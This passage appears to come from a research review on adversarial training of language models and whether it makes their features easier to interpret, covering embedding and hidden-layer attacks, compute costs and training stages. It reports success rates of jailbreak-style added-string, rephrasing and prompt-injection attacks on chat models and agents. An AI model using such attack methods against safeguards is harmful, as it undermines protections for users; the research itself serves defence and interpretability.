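Among versions of Gemma, the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under added strings had a correlation of 0.99, but the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that only four models were compared. It is also somewhat unclear what the models had learned. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their models tended to refuse requests phrased like the training examples ("Tell me...") and to accept the same requests phrased politely, whether or not the content was harmful. A feature behind such refusals might be easy to find, but it would represent the phrasing of a request rather than its harmfulness.

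*MixAT* suggests that training on shifted embeddings and training on rephrasings protect mainly against different attacks. On Llama 3 8B, embedding training cut the success rate of an added-string attack from 47.5% to 7.5%, but that of one rephrasing attack rose from 67.5% to 70%. Training Zephyr-7B only on rephrasings cut the success rate of a rephrasing attack from 87.5% to 2.5%, but that of the added-string attack fell only from 85% to 55%. After training on rephrased requests with shifted embeddings, which combines the two methods, at least one attack succeeded on 15% of requests, compared with about 70% after embedding training alone.

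Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, tried to explain the transfer mathematically. They studied a transformer with a single linear attention layer, which receives $N$ solved examples of a regression problem and has to solve another. The attacker changes the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$ each. After embedding training with radius $\varepsilon$, the expected error under attack satisfies:

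$$\text{error}\;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. For a given embedding matrix, a larger $\varepsilon$ lowers the bound, so robustness to shifted embeddings implies some robustness to changed inputs. But the inputs in this model are also continuous, so the proof leaves out the difficult step from continuous inputs to discrete text.

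Fu and Wang also tested six chat models. Embedding training made an added-string attack less successful on all six, for instance reducing its success rate from 84.6% to 12.6% on Vicuna-7B, and here a rephrasing attack became less successful as well. Ordinary answers also got worse. Mistral-7B's answers beat a reference model's 91% of the time before the training and 16% of the time after it. Some of the apparent robustness may therefore come from the models having become worse at answering anything.

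In *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), however, embedding training worked less well than training on text attacks. The paper studied prompt injection, in which a document that an AI agent reads contains an attacker's instructions. It tested six versions of embedding training, which added ten adjustable embeddings to the injected text in one of three places. The resulting models followed the injected instructions in 2.2% to 7.0% of tests, compared with 1.8% for a model trained on a fixed collection of text attacks. Because the embedding training added new embeddings instead of shifting existing ones, this result does not directly contradict the others.

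The older BERT results are closer to ordinary language processing, and they show almost no transfer from embedding training to word-swap attacks. On film reviews, four such attacks succeeded on average 62.0% of the time against standard BERT, about 61% after embedding training, and 56% to 57% after training on word swaps. On a second collection of reviews, embedding training made BERT more vulnerable. Altinisik and colleagues used a radius of 0.003, probably a tiny fraction of an embedding's length, so a larger radius might have worked better.

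Nobody has shown that the transfer extends to next-token prediction. The successes involve only refusal in chat models, and are clearest for added strings. Elimadi tested robustness only with embedding attacks. Anyone who trains a robust GPT-2 this way should measure how much typos and synonym swaps raise its loss before describing it as robust to changes in text.

### Directions towards real words

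Some researchers have tried to make embedding attacks readable by limiting their directions. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, let the attacker combine only directions that lead from a word to other words:

$$\delta=\sum_{k}\alpha_k d_k, \qquad d_k=\frac{w_k-w}{\lVert w_k-w\rVert_2}$$

Here $w$ is the embedding of the original word, $w_k$ is that of another word, and the attacker chooses the weights $\alpha_k$ within a limit on their total size. To save time, Sato and colleagues considered only each word's ten nearest neighbours. They interpret each shift as a substitution, so a shift mainly towards "worse" counts as replacing the original word with "worse".

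Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, pointed out that the weights can be negative or spread over several neighbours, so the shift may not lead towards any one word. Their alternative, sparse PGD, has three steps:

1. Calculate an ordinary embedding attack for every word.
2. Replace each shift with its projection onto the one neighbour direction that it most resembles.
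3. Keep only the largest shifts and set the others to zero.

They compared the methods on film reviews using perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text a lower probability. The original reviews scored 117.9. Unrestricted attacks raised this to 122.5, Sato's method to 123.9 and sparse PGD only to 119.0. The comparison is biased towards sparse PGD, because a text with fewer altered words is bound to be closer to the original.

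Limiting the directions weakens an attack of a given radius. In GPT-2 Small, ten neighbours span at most ten of the 768 dimensions. If the gradient pointed in a random direction, only about $\sqrt{10/768}\approx 0.11$ of its length would lie within that span, so the attack would need a radius nearly nine times as large for the same immediate effect. Barham and Feizi noticed that Sato's method used much larger shifts. A larger radius brings back the original problem, since a word's neighbours can include its opposite.

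Even when an attack is restricted to directions towards real words, the attacked point is usually not a word. If the nearest neighbour is at a distance of $r$, a shift of $0.1r$ covers a tenth of the way. Restricting the directions makes the attack easier to understand, but not necessarily the trained model. Restricted directions are most useful in a comparison with ten random directions at equal attack strength. If directions towards real words improve features more, the meaning of the directions matters. If both improve features equally, the meaning probably doesn't matter.

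### Keeping the radius meaningful

If shifts to the embeddings are limited to a fixed radius, a model can reduce their effect without becoming robust. When all its embeddings become ten times longer and the next layer adjusts to compensate, a shift of the same size has a tenth of the effect. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) identified this problem and prevented it by normalising the embeddings. Fu and Wang's bound has the same weakness, because $\varepsilon^4$ makes almost no difference when $\sigma_{\min}$ is large.

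Elimadi's radius grows with the average embedding length, so the model gains no protection from lengthening every embedding. It could still lengthen the embeddings of important tokens and shorten the rest, leaving the average unchanged. Setting each token's radius in proportion to its own embedding length would prevent that. Freezing the embeddings would too, but it would also stop the model from moving similar tokens apart, which may be part of how it becomes robust. Rescaling is somewhat harder in GPT-2 because it uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score predictions.

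Whichever remedy they choose, experimenters should report the lengths of the embeddings before and after training, and the radius as a share of those lengths. Absolute radii such as Altinisik's 0.003 and Fu and Wang's 0.05 are hard to compare across models.

### Hidden layers and attention

In latent adversarial training, which Casper recommended, the attacker shifts the activations of a hidden layer $\ell$:

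$$h_\ell(x)\;\rightarrow\; h_\ell(x)+\delta, \qquad \lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every } i$$

PGD finds the worst shift to the activations at layer $\ell$ by following gradients back from the output. The later layers learn to give the same output despite small errors in what they receive, which could reduce interference between the features they read from layer $\ell$. These features are more likely to be meanings or topics than those at the input. As with embeddings, there may be no text that produces many of the shifted activations, and a model can weaken the attack by making its activations larger.

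If an experimenter attacks and examines the same layer, the result is hard to interpret. For example, if a sparse autoencoder finds clearer features in layer 8 after training against attacks on layer 8, the training may have simplified only that layer. An experimenter should therefore attack one layer and examine several others.

In *Attention Meets Perturbations*, Kitada and Iyatomi (2021) studied a similar problem in recurrent networks, an older type of model that reads text one word at a time. They attacked the attention scores, which determine how much each word contributes to the output, by adding a vector of limited length to the scores of a whole sentence. They found this vector with a single gradient step. Training against this attack made the attention weights agree better with a gradient-based measure of word importance on all ten datasets.

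This is a real gain in consistency, but the weights they evaluated were computed directly from the scores they attacked. The more successful of their two methods was also designed to increase the differences in attention between words. Agreement between two measures from the same model also does not show that people understand either of them.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks

An attacker also needs a goal. An untargeted attack makes the right answer $y$ less likely, while a targeted attack makes a particular wrong answer $\hat y$ more likely:

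$$\delta_{\text{untargeted}}=\arg\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,x+\delta,y), \qquad \delta_{\text{targeted}}=\arg\min_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,x+\delta,\hat y)$$

Xhonneux and colleagues used targeted attacks, with a harmful answer as $\hat y$, and trained the model to give a fixed refusal instead. This suits a defence, but it mainly affects the features that separate refusing from complying. A study of features in general needs the untargeted version that Elimadi used, in which the attacker can exploit any feature that affects any prediction.

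Untargeted attacks on next-token prediction have a drawback of their own. The token that actually came next is often just one of several reasonable choices, so the attack may spend its effort making an arbitrary choice less likely. Sato and colleagues describe a version that avoids this by comparing the model's whole set of predictions before and after the attack:

$$\delta=\arg\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x+\delta)\big)$$

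KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The attack has to start from a random shift because the gradient is zero at the unaltered text. Training against the attack also has to include the ordinary loss, or the model could keep the divergence at zero by making the same prediction for every text.

### Recommended perturbation sets

For a first experiment on GPT-2 Small, the best main choice is an untargeted attack on embeddings, with a radius proportional to their norm, because it requires a manageable amount of compute and tests the superposition account directly. Training a second robust model on synonym swaps, even on a small amount of text, would test whether features become clearer when the model ignores changes that people also ignore. If only the embedding-trained model becomes easier to decompose, reduced interference is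 the more likely cause. If only the swap-trained model gets features that people can label more easily, ignoring the changes people ignore probably matters more than robustness in general.

| Perturbation set | What the model learns to ignore | Features it could clean up | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character edits | Typos and unusual spellings | Fragments of words, in early layers | Use as a test of transfer to real text. |
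| Synonym swaps | The choice among words of similar meaning | Concepts now split across several words | Train a second robust model, with people checking a sample of the swaps. |
| Rephrasings | The wording of whole sentences | Meanings and topics | Use if synonym swaps give a promising result. |
| Added strings | Irrelevant context | Responses to odd strings | Leave to research on jailbreaks. |
| Balls around embeddings | Small shifts that match no text | Overlapping features, mainly in early layers | Use for the main robust model, with a relative radius and an untargeted attack. |
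| Directions towards real words | Partial moves towards neighbouring words | Distinctions between related words | Compare with random directions at equal attack strength. |
| Hidden layers | Small errors in a layer's activations | Features that later layers read from it | Use as a follow-up, and examine layers other than the attacked one. |

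## Estimating the compute cost and what it rules out

Even with attacks on embeddings, adversarial training costs several times as much as ordinary training. GPT-2 Small is now cheap enough to train this way repeatedly, but training a model with billions of weights from scratch is too expensive for most research groups.

### Counting the operations

Let $N$ be the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so the pass takes about $2ND$ operations. The backward pass carries the gradient back through the activations and calculates how each weight should change, and each of these steps takes about another $2ND$ operations. Ordinary training therefore takes about $6ND$ operations in total.

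An attack step needs only the forward pass and the gradient through the activations, or $4ND$. It needs no weight gradients because the weights stay fixed while the attacker searches. After $k$ steps, a model trained as in Elimadi's experiment learns from both the original text and the attacked text, at $6ND$ each:

$$C_k = 4k\,ND + 6ND + 6ND = (4k+12)\,ND$$

With ten attack steps, this comes to $52ND$, about 8.7 times the compute of ordinary training. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts the compute for an attack step in the same way.

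In PyTorch, the usual `backward()` call also computes the weight gradients, which raises the compute for each attack step to $6ND$ and the total to $72ND$, or 12 times ordinary training. Requesting only the gradient with respect to the perturbation avoids this. It also keeps gradients left over from the attack out of the next weight update.

The formula omits the compute that attention layers use to compare tokens with each other. This would add at most about 15% at GPT-2's full context of 1,024 tokens, and because it affects every pass, the ratio of 8.7 hardly changes.

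An attack on a hidden layer takes less compute because backpropagation can stop at that layer. The code can also store the activations that enter the layer and reuse them at every step. If the attack is halfway up the network, the compute per step is about $2ND$ and the total falls to $32ND$.

### Budgets for three sizes of experiment

We can convert operations into dollars by assuming that a GPU performs 300 trillion operations per second and costs 3 dollars an hour. Timings by He and colleagues for embedding attacks on Nvidia H200 chips imply a slightly lower speed. The price comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who put the cost of running eight H100 chips for 3.04 hours at about 73 dollars (quoted in Willison, 2026).

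| Training | Cost in $ND$ | GPT-2 Small, 1 billion tokens | GPT-2 Small, 9.9 billion tokens | 7 billion weights, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 6 | $7.4\times10^{17}$ operations, 2 dollars | $7.4\times10^{18}$ operations, 20 dollars | $4.2\times10^{22}$ operations, 117,000 dollars |
| Robust model, ten attack steps | 52 | $6.4\times10^{18}$ operations, 18 dollars | $6.4\times10^{19}$ operations, 177 dollars | $3.6\times10^{23}$ operations, 1.0 million dollars |
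| Robust model, with unneeded weight gradients | 72 | $8.9\times10^{18}$ operations, 25 dollars | $8.8\times10^{19}$ operations, 246 dollars | $5.0\times10^{23}$ operations, 1.4 million dollars |
| Three arms, three seeds each | 210 | $2.6\times10^{19}$ operations, 72 dollars | $2.6\times10^{20}$ operations, 716 dollars | $1.5\times10^{24}$ operations, 4.1 million dollars |

The last row adds a third arm, trained on random shifts of the embeddings instead of attacks. This arm takes only $12ND$ because it involves no search for attacks, so the total compute for one seed of all three arms is $70ND$.

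Elimadi trained six robust models and one standard model on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, using 1 billion tokens for each. The total compute is $318ND$, which costs about 110 dollars at these rates. Another seed of the main robust model would have cost another 18 dollars. Unoptimised code might run two or three times slower, but even then, the cost of compute is not a good reason to train only one seed at this scale.

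Measuring the features adds little compute. Each of Elimadi's sparse autoencoders had about 19 million weights and trained on 300 million tokens. Training three such autoencoders and running the forward passes that supply their activations takes less than 3% of the operations used to train the robust model.

Training GPT-2 Small from scratch has also become cheap. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a contest to train a model of this size to a fixed loss on eight H100s. The post gives a starting time of 45 minutes in early 2024, or six GPU-hours, which is close to the 6.8 that the formula predicts for 9.9 billion tokens. By autumn 2025 the record was 2 minutes and 20 seconds, which costs about one dollar. At 8.7 times the price, a robust version would cost about 8 dollars.

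But these record-breaking recipes are risky to copy. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, another post about the contest, warns that some of the gains come from tuning to the benchmark and that the results may not hold at other scales. One of the improvements, value embeddings, also gives the attention layers a second source of information about each token. An attack on the input embeddings would not change that source, so the model could become robust by relying on it.

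The more serious problem is that a cheaply trained model may lack the behaviour that the experimenter wants to study. Elimadi trained a standard GPT-2 Small from scratch on 9.9 billion tokens of web text, and it chose the right name on only 55.4% of the "Anna and Tom" prompts, where guessing would give 50%. If the behaviour needed ten times as much text, a robust run would cost about 1,800 dollars. A larger model might learn it sooner. Karpathy spent 73 dollars training a model that scored slightly higher than the largest GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests. Three arms with three seeds each would cost 35 times as much as Karpathy's run, or about 2,600 dollars.

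A single adversarial training run with 7 billion weights and 1 trillion tokens would occupy 1,000 GPUs for two weeks. Only a large organisation is likely to pay for that, and it would need a reason other than interpretability. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) suggests one: a developer could pay for adversarial pretraining once and recover the cost by licensing the model, because its robustness would carry over to later tasks. The paper proves a result of this kind for simplified transformers that classify points from examples, which are very different from language models.

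### Searching over real tokens

Attacks made of real text take far more compute than embedding attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues compared their embedding attack with R2D2, an earlier method that trains chat models against added strings. R2D2 needed 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes to produce one adversarial example, while the embedding attack needed 10 of each, so R2D2 used 128.5 times as many passes in total. It needs so many forward passes because it uses the gradient only to choose which tokens to try, and then has to run a separate forward pass for each candidate.

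Over the whole training, R2D2 used 299 times as many passes as CAPO, one of the two embedding methods in the paper. This figure exaggerates the difference between the attacks, because R2D2 also processed about 22 times as many prompts. It trained for 2,000 updates on batches of 256 prompts, while CAPO trained for 360 updates on batches of 64. Per prompt, R2D2 used only about 13 times as many passes, since it refreshes its attacks every few updates instead of at every update.

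He and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained three language models as text classifiers. R2D2 took between 4 and 20 times as many operations per training example as an embedding attack. Updating the weights accounted for less than 3% of R2D2's operations, and the search for attacks accounted for the rest.

Running a fresh R2D2-style search for every training text would take about $5{,}150ND$ floating-point operations. For GPT-2 Small, this would cost roughly 1,800 dollars for 1 billion tokens, or 180 dollars for 100 million. For the 7-billion-weight model, it would cost about 100 million dollars. Discrete attacks are therefore affordable on a small model and a modest amount of text, though altering many words in a long passage would need a longer search than adding one string.

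R2D2's extra compute can be worthwhile. One of He's tasks involved checking passwords in inputs of 12 to 20 tokens, to which the attacker added ten more. The attack succeeded 88% of the time after training against shifts in a hidden layer, but 4% of the time after R2D2. On film reviews, which are much longer, training against hidden-layer shifts protected better than R2D2 against the same attack.

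### Savings that change the experiment

To save compute on larger models, researchers take shortcuts that make the results less useful for interpretability. Xhonneux and colleagues froze the original weights and trained low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the existing layers. They also stored each frozen weight in 4 bits and took the prompts they attacked from a narrow collection of harmful requests. The project still used at least 1,904 GPU-hours, and they left models with 70 billion weights to future work for lack of compute.

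Adapters save much less computation than their size suggests, because the gradient still has to pass through the frozen layers. Adversarial training with adapters takes $(4k+8)ND$ computation for $k$ attack steps, by He and colleagues' estimate. With ten attack steps, that is $48ND$ instead of $52ND$ without adapters, which saves 8%.

Training only an adapter mainly saves memory, because the optimiser stores extra numbers only for the weights it trains. The method proposed by He combines a very small adapter with a cheaper attack. On a model with 3 billion weights, it cut peak memory from 56 to 15 gigabytes but the time per step by only 13%. GPT-2 Small fits on one GPU with all its weights trainable, so there is little reason to use an adapter, which would limit how far features can change.

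Quantisation rounds the weights, which changes the activations, so the standard model needs to be quantised too. Narrow data is harder to correct for, because attacks on harmful requests mainly affect the features behind refusals.

Training a tiny model also saves compute. In *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025) trained a three-layer network with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens on simple children's stories. They replaced the repeated attack with a second loss, which teaches the model to produce embedding gradients from which the input tokens can be recovered. By the usual rule that differentiating a calculation takes twice as much compute as doing it, this needs roughly $12ND$, or double the compute of ordinary training. But a network trained to have informative gradients cannot show whether robustness produces them, and children's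 stories may contain few of the abstract features that researchers want to study.

### One-step attacks

Taking fewer attack steps saves compute. A single step reduces the total from $52ND$ to $16ND$, or 2.7 times ordinary training. Elimadi trained GPT-2 Small from scratch this way, and the resulting model had a loss of 1.20 under the one-step attack used in training but 24.70 under ten-step PGD. Giving every token in the vocabulary equal probability would produce a loss of 10.8, so the model did far worse than uniform guessing under the stronger attack.

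The low loss of 1.20 is just as suspicious. The speedrun's target for a model of this size is 3.28 on unaltered text from FineWeb, the collection that Elimadi used here, so the attacked text was probably easier to predict than ordinary text. This is probably because the attack's gradient depends on which token comes next, so the model can learn to identify that token from the direction of the shift. Such a model would develop features for decoding the attack, and those features might look very tidy in an autoencoder.

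Researchers who study image classifiers call this failure catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows it in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Around the 13th pass through the data, accuracy under the one-step attack suddenly rose on both training and test images, while test accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed. The rise on test images shows that the network had adapted to the weaker attack rather than memorised its training data.

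*Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) reports that the collapse can take only a few updates, so an experimenter has to check for it throughout training. *Fast is better than free* (2020) recommends measuring accuracy under PGD on a small batch and stopping when it drops. For GPT-2 Small, the experimenter could measure loss under PGD instead. With Elimadi's batch size of 524,288 tokens, a ten-step check on 16,000 tokens after every ten updates would add less than 1% to the compute needed for one-step training.

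Stopping training early avoids a collapse but may leave the model undertrained. Adding random noise to the one-step attack makes a collapse less likely without extra compute, but *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes that even an improved version of this method fails when the allowed changes are larger.

One-step training can work. When Xhonneux and colleagues used it with CAPO, the chat model became about as robust as with ten steps, though it lost slightly more general ability. But they fine-tuned only briefly, using adapters and a loss function that discouraged large departures from the original model. Training all the weights on a billion tokens gives a model more opportunity to exploit a weak attack. For GPT-2 Small, the one-step method would save about 12 dollars per run, which is hardly worth that risk.

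### Reused, outdated and borrowed attacks

Another shortcut uses each backward pass both to update the weights and to improve the attack. It repeats each batch several times so that the attack can build up. Each repetition takes $6ND$ FLOPs, so eight repetitions take $48ND$, almost as much as ten-step PGD on the same text. The shortcut saves compute by using less text. Training on 125 million different tokens eight times each takes the same compute as an ordinary run on 1 billion tokens. For a fair comparison, the standard model would need the same repetitions, because repetition alone may change features.

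Attacks can also become outdated as the weights change. In He and colleagues' version of R2D2, each round attacked 200 examples and then made 200 weight updates using a stored pool of attacks. On film reviews, added strings fooled the Llama model trained this way 58% of the time, compared with 8% after training on fresh embedding attacks. Outdated attacks may explain part of this difference, but the R2D2 run lasted only five rounds, and He and colleagues expect that more rounds would have helped.

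He and colleagues also tried computing attacks on a smaller copy of the model. They removed the 25% of neurons that mattered least to the loss from its MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process tokens separately. In a model with 1.4 billion weights, this saved about 20% of the operations, and the success rate of added strings after training rose only from 26% to 33%. Removing half the neurons raised it to 89%, close to the 97% for a model with no defence, and removing a random 25% raised it to 95%. Interpretability experiments have a further reason to avoid this method, because the attacks pass only through the neurons that the experimenter kept, so any change in the features may reflect that choice.

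The methods that need the least compute have no attacker. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) split words into tokens at random during training, so that "unreadable" might appear as "unre" and "adable". Models trained this way withstood random and adversarial changes to tokenisation better, while randomly split text lowered the accuracy of a normally trained Llama model by 29.8%. Each token still takes $6N$ operations, but the same text produces more tokens. Although this is not adversarial training, it could be added as an extra experimental arm that needs little compute, to test whether features improve without an attacker.

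## Choosing the stage of training at which to intervene

Experimenters also have to decide when to apply adversarial training. The robust image classifiers that Engstrom and colleagues studied were trained on adversarial inputs throughout, so the attacks influenced their features as they formed. Most language-model experiments start from a finished model, whose features come from ordinary training.

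This makes both positive and negative results ambiguous. If a robust language model's features are no clearer, adversarial training may not make language model features clearer, or it may have come too late to rebuild them. If the features are clearer, the cause may be the attacks or the additional training data. The four options are pretraining from scratch, continuing to train all the weights on general text, fine-tuning all the weights on a narrower task, and training only low-rank adapters.

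### Pretraining from scratch

Pretraining with attacks is closest to the image experiments because every feature can form under attack, but it is hard to get a model that is good enough to study.

Elimadi tried this first and ran into that difficulty. After 9.9 billion tokens, the standard model scored 55.4% on the Anna and Tom prompts, while OpenAI's released checkpoint (saved weights) scored 99.7%. There was therefore almost no behaviour to compare. Faithfulness scores are divided by the gap between a model's results on normal prompts and on prompts with the names swapped. When a model can't do the task, this gap is close to zero and the scores are mostly noise.

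Training on more text might have solved the problem. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked several abilities through the training of Pythia, a family of language models with many saved checkpoints. Attention heads are components that move information between tokens, and the ones that copy the right name appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens. Elimadi's 9.9 billion tokens is only slightly above this range, and the training text was different.

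Another solution is to study a behaviour that appears earlier. The Pythia models learned the Greater-Than task, in which they complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, soon after about 2 billion tokens. The failure also affects only the circuit test, because sparse autoencoders and human labelling need a reasonably good language model, but not one that can do the task used in that test.

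Intervening during pretraining has two other drawbacks. A robust model may learn more slowly, so differences between the models after equal numbers of tokens could reflect less learning rather than robustness. Comparing the robust model with a standard checkpoint that has the same loss on ordinary text would help to check for this. Models that start from different random weights can also develop different features under identical training, so the standard and robust models should share their starting weights and the order of their training text, and the experimenter should repeat the comparison with several sets of starting weights.

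### Continued training of all weights

Elimadi then trained a standard model and a robust model, both starting from OpenAI's checkpoint, on the same billion tokens in the same order, so the data alone cannot explain a difference between them. The released checkpoint would have been a poor control because circuits change even in ordinary training. In a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, Tigges and colleagues found that circuit sizes fluctuated and that one attention head began copying names after 4 billion tokens and stopped at 30 billion, although the model kept the ability.

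Even when the text is matched, a negative result may only mean that the 1,908 weight updates in Elimadi's experiment are too few to rebuild features. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured how long old features survive further training. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol had six interchangeable forms, then continued training on sequences that used only three of them. The models soon stopped producing the other three forms, but their activations continued to represent those forms as equivalent to the remaining ones for orders of magnitude more updates.

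The two changes also depended differently on the learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of each update. With Adam, a common optimiser, each update moves a weight by roughly $\eta$. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, $t$ updates move the weight by about $\eta t$. If it points in random directions, the moves partly cancel and the distance is about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of updates needed to cover a distance $d$ is therefore:

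$$t_{\text{steady}}\propto \frac{d}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}}\propto \left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^2$$

The models' output followed the first rule, and their activations followed the second. At a third of the learning rate, the output would take three times as long to change and the features nine times as long. Choosing a low learning rate to protect the model's abilities therefore makes a null result more likely.

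Luo and colleagues saw the same order of events in a transformer pretrained on English and French and then trained only on English. The model stopped producing French well before 100 updates, while its representations of French began to deteriorate only after about 100. Luo and colleagues found a similar separation in two larger coding models, but only in limited cases.

We cannot infer from these numbers how many updates GPT-2 needs. In the grammar experiment, random drift seems to have eroded the old features, because the new data did not penalize them. Adversarial training does penalize features that the attacker exploits, so it could change them much sooner. Weight decay can also speed up the loss of old features, over roughly $1/(\eta\lambda)$ updates, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay. With Elimadi's peak learning rate of 0.00005 and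 weight decay of 0.1, that is 200,000 updates, about 100 times the length of the run, so weight decay probably contributed little.

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) gives a theoretical reason why features may stay fixed during fine-tuning. In a simple three-layer linear network, part of the effect of a training step comes from reusing existing features and part from changing them. The part that comes from changing features is proportional to the square of the error signal, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. This signal is large in pretraining but small in fine-tuning if the model can already nearly do the task. It may not stay small in adversarial training, because a successful attack makes the error large again.

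Experimenters can check whether a null result means that the features never changed:

- **Reuse an old autoencoder.** Train a sparse autoencoder on the original checkpoint and apply it to both later models. If its error rises equally for both, the attacks have probably not changed the features much more than ordinary training did.
- **Measure throughout training.** If the difference between the models is still growing at the end, the run was too short. Elimadi saved checkpoints every 250 updates, which would be enough for this.
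- **Remove the attacks.** Train the robust model briefly on ordinary text. If it becomes vulnerable again almost immediately, the earlier training may have added a shallow defence and left most features intact.

### Fine-tuning on a narrower task

The last check is based on a method from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They trained small transformers to count one letter in a string, usually "a", then fine-tuned them to count "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so a model could keep counting "a" and add one. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons was enough for a model to count "a" well again. They call such a small addition to an existing ability a "wrapper".

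They found something similar in models that write children's stories. One model had learned to write plot twists and then been fine-tuned to avoid them, while another had been pretrained on stories without twists. At first, 12% of each model's stories contained a twist. After 30 updates on stories with twists, the share rose to 56% in the first model and 31% in the second. Higher learning rates generally changed the models more, so these results do not show that fine-tuning always leaves features intact.

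Changes to the weights are a poor guide to changes in features, because small changes to the weights can have large effects. *How fine can fine-tuning be?* (Radiya-Dixit, 2020) found that fine-tuned versions of BERT stayed close to the original weights, and that setting some of the original weights to zero was enough to teach BERT a new task.

In larger models, fine-tuning can preserve a circuit while adding to it. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, gave Llama-7B descriptions of objects in seven boxes and asked what one box contained. A circuit of 72 attention heads matched the full model's accuracy of 66%. Fine-tuning all the weights on arithmetic raised the model's accuracy to 82%, and the original circuit alone still reached 72%. But a new search in the fine-tuned model found a circuit of 175 heads, which included most of the old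 ones. This growth occurred without any attacks. If the fine-tuning had included attacks, researchers comparing the result with the original Llama could have wrongly attributed the larger circuit to the attacks.

The changes can be greater when a model starts out bad at the task. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained adapters on mathematical tasks that Pythia-1.4B usually failed. The circuits' connections changed at two to three times the rate of their components. This is evidence of rewiring, although part of the difference is automatic, because a component stays in a circuit as long as any of its connections remains.

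Adversarial fine-tuning can also change a model too much. *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* (Dong and Lin, 2021) reports that it makes models forget general linguistic features learned in pretraining. Such a model may be easier to decompose only because it represents less. The paper's remedy encourages the model to keep its pretrained features, which helps when the goal is robustness but would bias an interpretability experiment towards finding no change.

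The neuron study by Altinisik and colleagues illustrates the problem with positive results. They fine-tuned one standard and two robust versions of BERT to label parts of speech, attacking the embeddings of the robust versions during training. One robust version learned to label attacked text correctly, while the other learned to give the same answer before and after an attack.

They concluded that robust models had "more specialized" neurons because the words that most activated each label's neurons fitted the label more often. These words fitted 66% of the time in the first robust model, 53% in the second and 46% in the standard one. A second test used only the ten highest-ranked neurons to predict the labels. The first robust model, which had the best-fitting words, scored 35.3%, only 1.1 points above the standard model's 34.2%, while the second scored 38.6%.

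Even a larger gain would not show that adversarial training had changed BERT's features, because Altinisik and colleagues selected neurons separately in each model and did not report the same measurements for BERT before fine-tuning. Adversarial training may have created clearer neurons or led the model to use different ones that already existed. The score also measured the property the models were learning to label, so it may not reflect the features they use for anything else.

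### Low-rank adapters

Adapters limit what training can change. If $W$ is a weight matrix with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, an adapter of rank $r$ leaves it frozen and adds the product of two smaller matrices:

$$W' = W + BA, \qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times d}$$

The adapter can change this matrix's output in at most $r$ directions, whatever the input. In GPT-2 Small, a rank-8 adapter on a 768-by-768 matrix can change the output in at most 8 of 768 independent directions. That may be enough to teach the model a new behaviour, but reducing interference among thousands of features could require changes in many more directions. Changes accumulate across layers, so the limit on the whole model is looser.

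An adapter may produce similar behaviour to full fine-tuning while changing the features less. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, continuing number sequences, Pythia's accuracy rose from 15.7% to 91.5% with full fine-tuning and to 92.7% with rank-32 adapters, but only to 67.1% with rank-2 adapters. A null result with adapters is therefore weak evidence unless it persists at higher ranks.

Adapters can still change how a model represents one distinction. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) trained two sets of adapters for Llama 2 7B Chat, one against attacks on the embeddings and the other against attacks on the fourth layer's activations. They paired 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones and calculated the difference in activations for each pair. They then used singular value decomposition to find the directions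 that accounted for most of the variation in these differences.

| Model | First direction | Second direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 49.4% | 4.8% | 54.2% |
| Trained with embedding attacks | 43.8% | 4.8% | 48.6% |
| Trained with hidden-layer attacks | 54% | 20% | 74% |

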